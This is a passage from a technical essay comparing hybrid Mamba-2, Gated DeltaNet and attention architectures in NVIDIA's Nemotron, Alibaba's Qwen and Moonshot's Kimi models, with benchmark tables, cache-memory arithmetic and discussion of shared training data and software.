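On the variable task, the transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example in its prompt. On the first task, Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents confused the hybrid's recurrent state, since the question comes only at the end. They also found the hybrid more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. On one set of questions, its score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2 depending on the wording, while the transformer's stayed between 15.3 and 17.7.

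Two models like these could be useful for checking each other on long documents, since each did much better than the other on some tasks. But task averages give only indirect evidence about r, the correlation between the models' failures, because they don't show which questions each model got wrong.

### Nemotron-H

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) applies the 8% rule from this study to models trained on up to 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA did this because of the rise of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so full attention requires a lot of computation. The table follows the design from the 2024 study to December 2025.

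| Model | Published | Mamba-2 layers | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Layer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid in the 2024 study, 8B | June 2024 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 6:1 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | April 2025 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 6:1 |
| Nemotron-H 56B | April 2025 | 54 | 10 | 54 | 5.4:1 |
| Nemotron-H 47B | April 2025 | 44 | 5 | 49 | 8.8:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 23 | 6 | 23, all mixtures of experts | 3.8:1 |

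NVIDIA compared Nemotron-H 56B with two open transformers, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, on 17 tests. Nemotron-H had the best score on nine, Qwen on seven and Llama on one. With inputs of about 65,000 tokens, Nemotron-H produced 2.4 times as much text per chip as either transformer. The 8B model was 1.8 times as fast as Qwen-2.5 7B and three times as fast as Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the 56B model's speed advantage comes from being smaller than the transformers it was compared with, and inputs this long favor hybrids. NVIDIA also ran its own models on different software from the transformers.

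A better test of the architecture is to compare Nemotron-H 8B with Nemotron-T, an eight-billion-parameter transformer that NVIDIA trained on the same data. In the published scores, the hybrid was ahead on eight of 15 tests and behind on seven, although NVIDIA counts seven wins in its text. The scores average 64.0 for the hybrid and 63.7 for the transformer. The hybrid's largest deficit, 2.9 points, was on the hardest mathematics problems. The hybrid did not have the clear lead seen in the 2024 study, though the tests and settings had also changed. The main argument for Mamba-2 in Nemotron-H is therefore speed, at roughly equal quality.

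The 47B model is a compressed version of the largest model, the 56B. NVIDIA wanted it to handle a million tokens on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, where the 56B model's weights alone would take 29.5 GB at four bits per parameter. Engineers removed one layer at a time and measured how much the model's internal output changed. They used these measurements to assemble about 400 smaller candidates, tested the most promising, and trained the best one on 63 billion tokens to imitate the original model.

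The compressed model has half as many attention layers as the original, and its MMLU score is only 0.6 points lower. Some attention layers were among the least important in the original network, while pruning parts of the Mamba layers caused severe losses. This differs from the findings on small hybrids, in which attention did nearly all the long-distance retrieval and the recurrent layers seemed much less important. However, the tests that guided the compression were mostly short, and Mamba layers can matter a great deal for short texts without retrieving anything from far back.

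### Old recipes for a new layer

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-H with methods it had developed for transformers. To save computation, it trained the 56B hybrid mostly with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. It had first tested this method on pairs of 8B transformers, one trained in each format. The training software, Megatron-LM, also came from its work on transformers, and the methods for selecting web text built on those for the earlier Nemotron-4.

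Other models generated much of the training text. Mistral NeMo 12B, a transformer, rewrote web pages, producing more than 1.8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B to turn mathematical documents into dialogues, and Mixtral to write programming problems and solutions. Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 generated some of the questions and answers. As with Jamba's synthetic examples, the hybrid could pick up these models' errors from the text they generated.

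The later stages of training transferred just as easily. In a smaller experiment, NVIDIA gave a hybrid and a transformer with the same pretraining data similar fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The hybrid scored 74.7 on a test of following instructions and the transformer scored 74.3. On mathematics they scored 68.5 and 68.8. This helps developers, who can keep using their methods and their staff's experience. But a flaw in those methods could then affect both kinds of model, which limits how well architectural diversity works as a hedge.

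Hybrids also resemble transformers internally. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, looked for a handful of internal values thousands of times larger than the rest, a known feature of transformers. These values persist through most of a transformer's layers, while in Nemotron-H and other hybrids they rise sharply just before each attention layer. The more attention layers a hybrid has, the closer it comes to the transformer's pattern.

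Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values at the input of every attention layer in six hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, and average accuracy fell by 22% to 64%. They did not run this experiment on Nemotron-H. If it behaves similarly, disturbing these few values could greatly reduce its accuracy, even though it has few attention layers.

### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA next replaced the feed-forward layers with mixtures of experts, as AI21 had done in half of Jamba's layers, and kept the mixers unchanged. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the resulting model. Each mixture has 128 experts, from which a router picks six for each token, plus two that are always active. The model has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

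Nemotron 3 Nano accepts up to a million tokens, and its small attention cache makes this practical. Each of its six attention layers has two key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, one token adds 2 × 6 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 6,144 bytes to the cache, so a text of 1,048,576 tokens needs 6 GB. Jamba needed 4 GB for a quarter of that length. Nano uses less memory per token because it stores much less in each attention layer, even though it has more of these layers than Jamba.

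The 23 Mamba-2 layers add a fixed amount of memory. Each has 64 heads, and each head stores a table of 64 by 128 numbers, so together the layers hold about 12 million numbers. The KV cache of the six attention layers reaches that size after about 3,900 tokens, so in a long conversation it takes up far more memory than the Mamba-2 layers do.

On one NVIDIA chip, with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, Nano generated text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B, a transformer of almost the same size, and 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. NVIDIA reports that Nano's accuracy was equal or better. The comparison with Qwen is fairer because Nano and Qwen used the same number format, while GPT-OSS used a different one. Neither comparison isolates the mixer's effect, since the models also differ in training data and many design details.

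Nano learned a good deal from Qwen models, though its speed may set it apart from them. A Qwen3 model with the same 30-billion-parameter design rewrote web pages for Nano's pretraining, and one part of this work produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Larger Qwen models wrote scientific questions and answered them, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied answers to mathematics and programming problems. In the final stage, a reward model scored Nano's replies to teach it which ones people prefer. NVIDIA calls the reward model Qwen-3-Nemotron-235B, which suggests that it is an adapted Qwen transformer. A user who paired Nano with Qwen3 as a hedge would have two architectures, but their answers would to some extent reflect the same source.

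Together with Nano, NVIDIA (2025) announced two larger hybrids, Super and Ultra, for the following months. Their new features were a modified mixture of experts called LatentMoE, training with four-bit numbers, and extra layers that speed up generation. All of these are additions around the Mamba-2 and attention layers. In April 2026 NVIDIA followed with a multimodal model, which *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes. The series has since reached version 3.5, which includes the Super VL model that AI21 trained to resist hidden instructions. (NVIDIA researchers also made a separate hybrid, Jet-Nemotron, by converting a trained transformer.)

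### Swapping the mixer

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), a paper by three NVIDIA researchers, tests how easily the recurrent layer can be replaced. The researchers built three models in the style of Nemotron 3 Nano, each with 31.6 billion parameters, and trained them on 300 billion tokens. All three had the same attention layers, recurrent state size, number of active parameters and training recipe. One used Mamba-2 layers, one used Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one used the researchers' own Gated DeltaNet-2.

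The three layers are easy to exchange because they take the same inputs and keep the same kind of state. They differ mainly in how they update it. Write S̄_t for the old state after decay. In the notation used earlier for Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet-2 updates the state by

S_t = S̄_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_t^T

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The term with b_t retrieves what the state already holds under the new key, so that the layer can erase it. The term with w_t sets how much of the new value to write. If b_t is 0, w_t is 1 and the decay is a single number, the layer erases nothing and the formula is the same as Mamba-2's. KDA also erases, but it uses one number to control both erasing and writing. Gated DeltaNet-2 keeps KDA's separate decay rate for each entry of the key.

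| Recurrent layer | Knowledge (two MMLU tests) | Code | Mathematics | Common sense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 60.1 |
| KDA | 48.7 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 62.7 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best score on nine of ten tests. Hatamizadeh and colleagues were testing their own method, and 300 billion tokens is only about 1% of what Nano trained on, so the ranking might change in a full-scale model. Their experiment also has no version with attention in every layer, so it doesn't show how a transformer would have done. It is better evidence that the recurrent layer can be swapped, since the researchers got a working model each time they changed it, with only slight adjustments to the size of the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter counts equal.

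The choice of mixer did matter, with a spread of 6 points in mathematics. AI21 had found that Mamba-2's larger state brought no benefit once a model had some attention, but the new result suggests that a better rule for updating the state can still help. Developers can now adopt such a rule without rebuilding the model, so new recurrent layers are easy to absorb and will probably reach the market inside otherwise familiar systems.

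### Training software

Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source software for training large models, divides a model among thousands of chips. For their 2024 study, Waleffe and colleagues wrote Mamba and Mamba-2 layers for it and combined them with its existing attention and feed-forward layers. Mamba-2 was easier to fit in because chips that share a layer must exchange results only once per layer, as in a transformer, while the original Mamba requires two exchanges. On 1,024 chips, the hybrid used 29.9% of the hardware's theoretical computing power and the transformer used 30.7%, so the new layers barely reduced efficiency. The team released the code.

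Other developers then built on it. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi makes Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids with up to 34 billion parameters. Unlike the layers in Jamba and Nemotron, its layers run attention and Mamba-2 in parallel on the same input and combine their outputs. According to NVIDIA, TII contributed this parallel layer to Megatron Core, the library underlying Megatron-LM. Users can now choose it alongside Mamba, attention and feed-forward layers.

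TII also wrote the complete Falcon-H1 model for Megatron Bridge, a companion library that can convert the model's weights to and from the format of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This was awkward because each Mamba layer stores several kinds of parameters in one large table, and the software must divide them correctly among the chips. State-space layers are also prone to jumps in training error, so TII carried over a set of fixed multipliers that reduce them. AI21 had to find its own remedy for these jumps in Jamba, but a company that starts now can reuse existing solutions for both the jumps and the division of parameters.

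### Chips and serving software

Developers need kernels, small programs that each carry out one calculation very fast on the chip. NVIDIA (2026) describes three new ones for Mamba-2, which engineers at the trading firm Jane Street wrote and then optimised with NVIDIA. The kernels follow Dao and Gu's chunked method. The first adds up the logarithms of the decays to obtain their products with little computation. The second updates the state between chunks, and the third computes the output.

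The second and third kernels use Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA's chips that multiply matrices and also make attention fast. The engineers arranged the data to suit other features of the same chips and wrote the code in a language NVIDIA designed for that hardware. A Mamba-2 layer could in principle run on other hardware, but work like this gives developers another reason to stay with NVIDIA. It is also an example of the hardware lottery, AI researchers' term for ideas succeeding partly because they suit the available machines.

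Hybrids were difficult to run on servers that handle many users at once. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) explains how the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for this purpose, dealt with the problem. vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens and adds blocks as the text grows. In Nemotron Nano 12B v2, one of NVIDIA's hybrids, each block takes about 64 KB and a Mamba state takes about 2.57 MB. The state never grows, but it changes with every token. At 128,000 tokens, the KV cache is nearly 200 times as large as the Mamba state, but for a short text the state is larger.

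An older version of vLLM reserved separate memory for the Mamba states, and users had to guess how many texts it would handle at once. Guessing too high could make it run out of memory and crash, while guessing too low meant it served fewer users than it could have. The new version manages the memory for Mamba and attention together. It enlarges the attention blocks until they are about the size of the Mamba state, which took 672 tokens in one case, and pads the small remaining gap.

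With this and other changes, throughput rose by 2% to 18% for the NVIDIA model and by up to 91% for a small hybrid from IBM. These gains are relative to the older version of vLLM, so they do not show how hybrids compare with transformers. vLLM now also runs Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and MiniMax-Text-01, so their developers did not have to persuade users to install separate programs.

The work also introduced a bug that a pure transformer could not have had. Attention and Mamba layers shared memory but arranged their data differently, so writing a Mamba state could corrupt the stored keys and values of another block. The developers found the problem while debugging and changed the layout. A similar bug in a released version could affect hybrids from several companies at once, but not pure transformers.

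Other faults could disrupt both hybrids and transformers, including a defect in an NVIDIA chip or an error in the code that vLLM uses for both. That shared code includes the attention kernels and the scheduler, which decides when to process each request. To protect against such faults, a company would have to run its second model on different software, and preferably on different chips, but it would then lose much of the saving that made a hybrid attractive.

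## Qwen: from a test model to the main product line

NVIDIA generated some of Nemotron's training text with transformers from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Since 2025 Qwen has in turn relied on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that NVIDIA researchers helped to invent. Alibaba first tried the layer in a separate model, Qwen3-Next, and moved it into its main series five months later. The same team had released a series of transformers shortly before, so outsiders can compare a hybrid with its developer's earlier models.

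### The delta rule

Plain linear attention adds each new value to whatever the state already holds. Suppose values are single numbers and every key has length 1, so the dot product of a key with itself is 1. A text gives an account balance as 3 and later corrects it to 5, and the layer writes both values under the same key. A query with that key then returns 3 + 5 = 8 instead of the corrected balance, 5.

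With the delta rule, the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. It reads the 3, calculates 5 − 3 = 2 and adds 2 to the state, so the query returns 5. A write strength β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference the layer adds. At full strength the query returns 5, at β = 0.5 it returns 4, and at β = 0 the old value of 3 remains. For vectors, the rule is:

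S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The product S_(t-1) k_t is the value that the state currently returns for the new key.

Similar keys still interfere under this rule, because writing a new entry alters older entries with similar keys. In the earlier example, v_1 is stored under (1, 0), v_2 under (0, 1) and then v_3 under (0.6, 0.8). At full write strength, the key (0.6, 0.8) returns exactly v_3, which plain linear attention would mix with the other two. But the key (1, 0) now returns 0.64 v_1 − 0.48 v_2 + 0.6 v_3 instead of v_1.

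The delta rule dates from 1960, and researchers built it into a linear-attention layer called DeltaNet in 2021. Few people used DeltaNet at first because it was slow to train. In 2024 Songlin Yang and others sped up training by computing the layer in chunks, as Mamba-2 does.

### Gated DeltaNet

DeltaNet had another weakness. It corrects one entry at a time, so it cannot quickly clear its state when the subject changes. Mamba-2 can do that, but its decay weakens every entry equally. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two methods:

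S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − a_t S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The decay gate a_t sets how much of the old state survives, and the write gate β_t sets how strongly the new value replaces what remains under its key. The layer computes both from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1. If a_t is close to 1, the layer behaves like DeltaNet, and if a_t is close to 0, it forgets almost everything. In the bank example, a full-strength write returns 5 whatever the decay, because the layer subtracts whatever is left of the 3. The decay then affects only what the state holds under other keys. (Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay for each entry of the key.)

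Yang, of MIT's computer science laboratory, did this research as an intern at NVIDIA, where Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh worked. The three researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested whether the models could retrieve one planted item from a long text. The surrounding text was repetitive filler in one test and real essays in another.

| Recurrent layer | Filler, 8,000 tokens | Essays, 4,000 tokens |
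|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 |

A model has little to store from filler text, so DeltaNet did well without any decay, while Mamba-2 lost the item it had to retrieve. Essays fill the state with other material, which DeltaNet could not clear. Gated DeltaNet did well with both kinds of text, although its score on essays also dropped at 8,000 tokens, to 29.6.

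Attention was still better at retrieval from real documents. On six such tests, a transformer averaged 37.0, while pure Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6, barely above Mamba-2's 29.8. Two hybrids averaged 39.0 and 40.1. Their attention layers covered only the latest 2,000 tokens, but Yang and colleagues had cut the inputs to that length, so the layers covered practically the whole input.

### Qwen3-Next

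Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025. On the 11th of that month, vLLM (2025) published instructions for running it. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token. Qwen describes its 48 layers as 12 groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. In total, the model has 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers, each followed by a mixture of experts.

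The attention layers use softmax attention with an output gate, which lets the network scale down an attention head's output before passing it on. Each layer has two key-value heads of size 256. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes to the KV cache across the 12 attention layers, or 6 GB for a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model accepts without special adjustment. If all 48 layers used the same attention, the cache would take 24 GB.

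In its announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, Alibaba Cloud attributes the design to two trends, towards longer texts and towards more parameters. The company found linear attention fast but weak at recall, and standard attention computationally demanding. It reports that the new model matched or slightly exceeded Qwen3-32B, an ordinary transformer, using 9.3% of the training compute. Qwen3-Next also processed input nearly seven times as fast at 4,000 tokens and more than ten times as fast beyond 32,000. It generated output nearly four times as fast at the shorter length and more than ten times as fast at the longer ones.

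Qwen3-Next is faster largely because it uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The recurrent layers cannot account for most of the speedup, because Qwen3-Next was already several times faster at 4,000 tokens, where attention is a modest part of the total computation. They are more likely to help explain the further gain on long texts.

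A third cause of the training saving is that Qwen3-Next trained on only 15 trillion tokens from a corpus of 36 trillion. Alibaba reports that it needed less than 80% of the GPU hours used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier mixture-of-experts transformer that also uses about three billion parameters per token. If the older model trained on the entire corpus, Qwen3-Next used 42% as many tokens, and each may have taken up to 1.9 times as many GPU hours. Qwen3-Next still scored higher on most tests, so it learned more from each token, but the mixer was only one of several changes that could explain this.

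Qwen3-Next had mixed results against Qwen3-235B, a much larger transformer. Among the versions tuned to follow instructions, Qwen3-Next scored lower on a broad knowledge test (80.6 against 83.0) but higher on programming problems (56.6 against 51.8). It scored 13.2 against 32.5 in simulated telephone-company support, where a model must use software tools while talking to a customer. On the RULER long-text tests, it matched or beat Qwen3-235B at almost every length up to 256,000 tokens. It then fell behind, scoring 80.3 against 84.5 at one million tokens, although the two models used different methods to handle texts beyond their normal limit.

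### The evidence for a 3:1 ratio

Alibaba Cloud reported in 2025 that a 3:1 mixture consistently outperformed both pure designs, and that Gated DeltaNet was better than Mamba-2 at in-context learning. The announcement gave no figures for either claim. Eleven months later the Qwen team published a comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

It trained three 28-layer models with 25 billion parameters, three billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens. The first used full attention in every layer. The second used full attention in every fourth layer and sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens, in the rest. The third replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. The average in the table includes nine tests, three of which are also shown separately.

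| Sequence mixers | Average | Mathematics (MATH) | Code in several languages (MultiPL-E) | Code (EvalPlus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.9 | 49.4 | 39.7 | 51.0 |
| Sliding window, one full-attention layer in four | 51.2 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 52.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one full-attention layer in four | 53.8 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 49.7 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. The sliding-window model, which has no recurrent layers, had about a third of the hybrid's average lead over full attention, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer full-attention layers. The training runs were also short, and NVIDIA's 2024 study showed that such rankings can change with more training.

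Both hybrids had the same ratio, so this comparison supports mixing the two kinds of layer but not choosing 3:1 over, for example, 7:1. The Qwen team says 3:1 balances efficiency and quality well, and that periodic full attention matters especially for long texts.

Scaling experiments by the developers of Olmo, a family of fully open models, provide outside support. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that a 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed best, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet, a transformer, a Mamba-2 hybrid and pure Mamba-2. The order held as the models grew. But NVIDIA had found a Mamba-2 hybrid better than a transformer, so the ranking of recurrent layers probably depends on details of the design and training.

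### Qwen3.5 and the main series

In February 2026 Alibaba began releasing Qwen3.5, its next main series. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* states that the series uses the Qwen3-Next architecture. The first and largest open model had 397 billion parameters. Alibaba also sells access to a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, which accepts a million tokens by default. The table compares these models with a later test model, using layer counts from Qwen and other model cards.

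| Model | Parameters (active) | Gated DeltaNet layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 80B (3B) | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B (all) | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B (all) | 48 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B (17B) | 45 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B (6B), plus 51B in lookup tables | 36 | 12, sparse |

The models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters use ordinary feed-forward layers instead of mixtures of experts. Alibaba therefore treated the recurrent layer as a general replacement for most attention, not just as something to pair with mixtures of experts in very large models.

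The speed figures for Qwen3.5 are more informative than those for Qwen3-Next. The 397B Qwen3.5 model generated text 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-235B with 32,000 tokens of context and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. It uses 17 billion parameters per token and the older model uses 22 billion, a difference too small to explain either figure. The advantage roughly doubled at the longer context length, as expected for a model with a smaller cache. Other changes, such as predicting several tokens at once, may also have contributed.

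Alibaba attributes most of the gains from post-training to a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The new layer made the model cheaper to run, but by Alibaba's account much of the improvement in quality came from methods that apply equally to transformers.

Alibaba kept this pairing of layers through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an announcement by LMSYS, which develops SGLang, a program for running models. The flagship Qwen3.8, which also combines Gated DeltaNet with gated attention, has 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers, according to the cloud company Vultr.

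### Replacing the remaining attention

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, presents it as an experimental preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model keeps the Gated DeltaNet layers, but the remaining quarter of its layers now use sparse attention, which reads only a selected part of the earlier text. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had turned to sparse attention in June.

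A small component called the indexer selects which tokens the attention layer reads. It groups earlier tokens into blocks of four, averages the keys in each block, and scores every block against the current query. The attention layer then reads the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any tokens at the end that do not yet fill a block. That is less than 1% of a 262,144-token text. The KV cache must still hold every token, because a later query may select any of them, so the method reduces computation and memory traffic more than memory use.

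Alibaba first trained the model with full attention and converted it to sparse attention near the end of pretraining. It trained the indexer on about two billion tokens to reproduce the attention weights of the existing layers, then trained the entire model with sparse attention for another 200 billion tokens. In the team's tests, the sparse version averaged 76.8 on eight short-text benchmarks, against 75.9 for full attention. On a test with eight planted items in a million tokens, it scored 26.4 against 20.7. At that length, the attention layers ran 7.6 times as fast reading the input and 4.9 times as fast generating text, although the speed-up for the complete model must be smaller.

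No layer in Flash-Next now attends to the full text directly, but the model still retrieves information much as a transformer does. It applies softmax attention to the tokens it selects, and the indexer learned its choices from full attention. If those attention weights were too high for the wrong passages, the indexer could have learned the same mistake. The indexer also adds a new way to fail, since a block it does not select is available only through the compressed recurrent state.

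Flash-Next also changes other parts of the network. Transformers carry each token's vector from layer to layer along a single path, and every layer adds its output to that path. Flash-Next has four parallel paths, with learned gates that control what each layer reads from them. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that this change raised the average on the same nine tests from 50.9 to 54.7 in a separate experiment. Replacing most of the attention produced a gain of about the same size, so a developer looking for better models has no special reason to concentrate on the mixer.

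The team also tried removing explicit position information from the attention layers, as AI21 had done in Jamba. This hardly changed pretraining results, and the fault appeared only after post-training, when the model much more often failed to stop writing.

### Qwen3-Next and its transformer predecessors

The table compares Qwen3-Next with the Qwen3 transformers at the six levels where two systems can differ. It covers only what Alibaba has disclosed in its announcement and model card.

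| Level | Changed in Qwen3-Next | Same as in Qwen3, or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mixer | Gated DeltaNet in 36 of 48 layers; output gates and larger heads in the other 12 | Softmax attention in those 12 layers |
| Remainder of the network | 512 experts instead of 128; different normalisation; prediction of several tokens at once | Mixture of experts; Alibaba mentions no change of tokenizer |
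| Training data | A smaller amount | All 15 trillion tokens come from Qwen3's corpus |
| Training and post-training methods | Fixes for unstable and slow reinforcement learning | Instruction-following and reasoning versions, as before; teacher models undisclosed |
| Software and chips | New code for the recurrent layers | Existing programs such as vLLM and SGLang |
| Organisation | Nothing disclosed | The same team and company |

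The overlap is clearest in the data. Alibaba drew the 15 trillion tokens uniformly from the older corpus, so any text that appears there many times is almost certain to appear in the sample. If someone had planted ten copies of a false document in the full corpus, and each copy had an independent 15-in-36 chance of selection, the probability that Qwen3-Next's sample contained none of them would be (21/36)^10, or about 0.5%.

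Less is public about post-training. Alibaba Cloud reports that combining hybrid attention with very sparse experts had made reinforcement learning unstable and inefficient, and that the team solved the problem. It does not describe the solution or the stages of training, or say whether a larger Qwen model supplied example answers, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the two generations learned the same errors from a shared teacher model.

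Olmo Hybrid shows more clearly what happens when the recipe stays the same. The seven-billion-parameter model is almost identical to the transformer Olmo 3 except for its architecture. After the developers gave it Olmo 3's post-training, it did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Interconnects guesses that the hybrid is a different enough student to need different teachers. In NVIDIA's smaller experiment, by contrast, similar post-training gave a hybrid and a transformer nearly equal scores. The Olmo result suggests that a new mixer can change what a model learns from the same post-training, which is mildly encouraging, though indirect, evidence for the diversity hedge.

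Qwen's hybrid models still share some internal features with transformers. Alibaba reports that its output gates help eliminate the extremely large internal values seen in transformers and Nemotron-H. When Su and colleagues added such gates to the full-attention layers of small hybrids, the values shrank but did not disappear. Su and colleagues also found the same pattern of large values in Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, even though all of them have output gates.

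Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3 in more respects than Qwen3-Next does. Alibaba Cloud lists stricter data filtering, far more text paired with images, a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens instead of 150,000, and support for 201 languages and dialects instead of 119. These changes may do more than the recurrent layers to make the two generations fail on different questions, particularly in languages that Qwen3 did not cover. They also make the pair less useful for research, because nobody can tell how much of any difference in their errors comes from the recurrent layers.

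## Kimi: linear attention at 2.8 trillion parameters, and its spread to rivals

In October 2025, seven weeks after Qwen3-Next appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters. The model was Moonshot's first test of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a refined version of Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3-Next. Moonshot's largest model at the time, Kimi K2, was a transformer. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses KDA in most of its layers. At least three other developers have adopted KDA.

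### A separate decay for each channel

Gated DeltaNet applies a single decay to its whole state, so clearing out an old subject weakens everything else by the same proportion. KDA has a separate decay for each entry, or channel, of the key. Cerruti and colleagues write the two layers in a common notation, which shows how little else differs. The KDA update is:

S̄_t = S_(t-1) Diag(a_t)

S_t = S̄_t + β_t (v_t − S̄_t k_t) k_t^T

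Here a_t is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and Diag(a_t) is a table with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the state by this table scales each column by its own decay. The second line is the same delta rule as in Gated DeltaNet, so the two layers are identical if all d decays are equal.

Suppose values are single numbers and keys have two channels. The layer has stored 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so its state is the row (3, 7). Gated DeltaNet applies one decay to both channels, so a decay of 0.1 shrinks the state to (0.3, 0.7). KDA can use a separate decay for each channel, such as (1, 0.1), which gives (3, 0.7) and so keeps the first value while cutting the second to a tenth.

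Real keys in these models have 128 channels, and a typical key is non-zero in most of them, so the separation is less clean. The channels can still work on very different timescales. *Super Apriel* (2026), which describes another model with KDA layers, suggests that some channels hold lasting facts while others serve as working memory.

The finer decay makes fast training harder because the chunked calculation divides by products of decays, which can become too small for the low-precision arithmetic that chips do fastest. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by using the same key to erase the old value and write the new one, where a more general layer would allow two different vectors. This restriction removes several matrix multiplications. Songlin Yang, a co-inventor of Gated DeltaNet, co-wrote the paper.

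### Choosing the layer ratio

Kimi Linear combines KDA with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of full attention from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. MLA stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for each head, which makes its KV cache unusually small. To choose the ratio of KDA to MLA layers, Moonshot trained 16-layer models with the same computing budget and settings.

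The table gives their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 5.65 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.65 equally likely tokens. The validation text was high-quality and differed considerably from the training text.

| Ratio of KDA to attention layers | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 (attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
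| 1:1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Moonshot chose a 3:1 ratio, which had the lowest error and needs less memory than 1:1. *Kimi Linear* calls the validation result at 7:1 significantly worse, but the difference is under 1%, and a 7:1 model would need half the cache of a 3:1 model. Replacing one function in the output gate with another raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81, about three times the effect of moving from 3:1 to 7:1. The experiment therefore supports a broad range of ratios, and 3:1 is a sensible choice within it. Perplexity is also a poor measure of exact retrieval from long texts.

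### The matched comparison

For the main experiment, Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active. One used MLA in every layer. The other two were 3:1 hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with KDA. The first two rows of the table are simple averages of the published scores.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
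|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tests after pretraining | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 12 tests after fine-tuning | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Eight long-text tests, 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| *Individual tests:* | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge), after pretraining | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| EvalPlus (code), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| RULER (artificial long-text tasks) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
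| Frames (questions over several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

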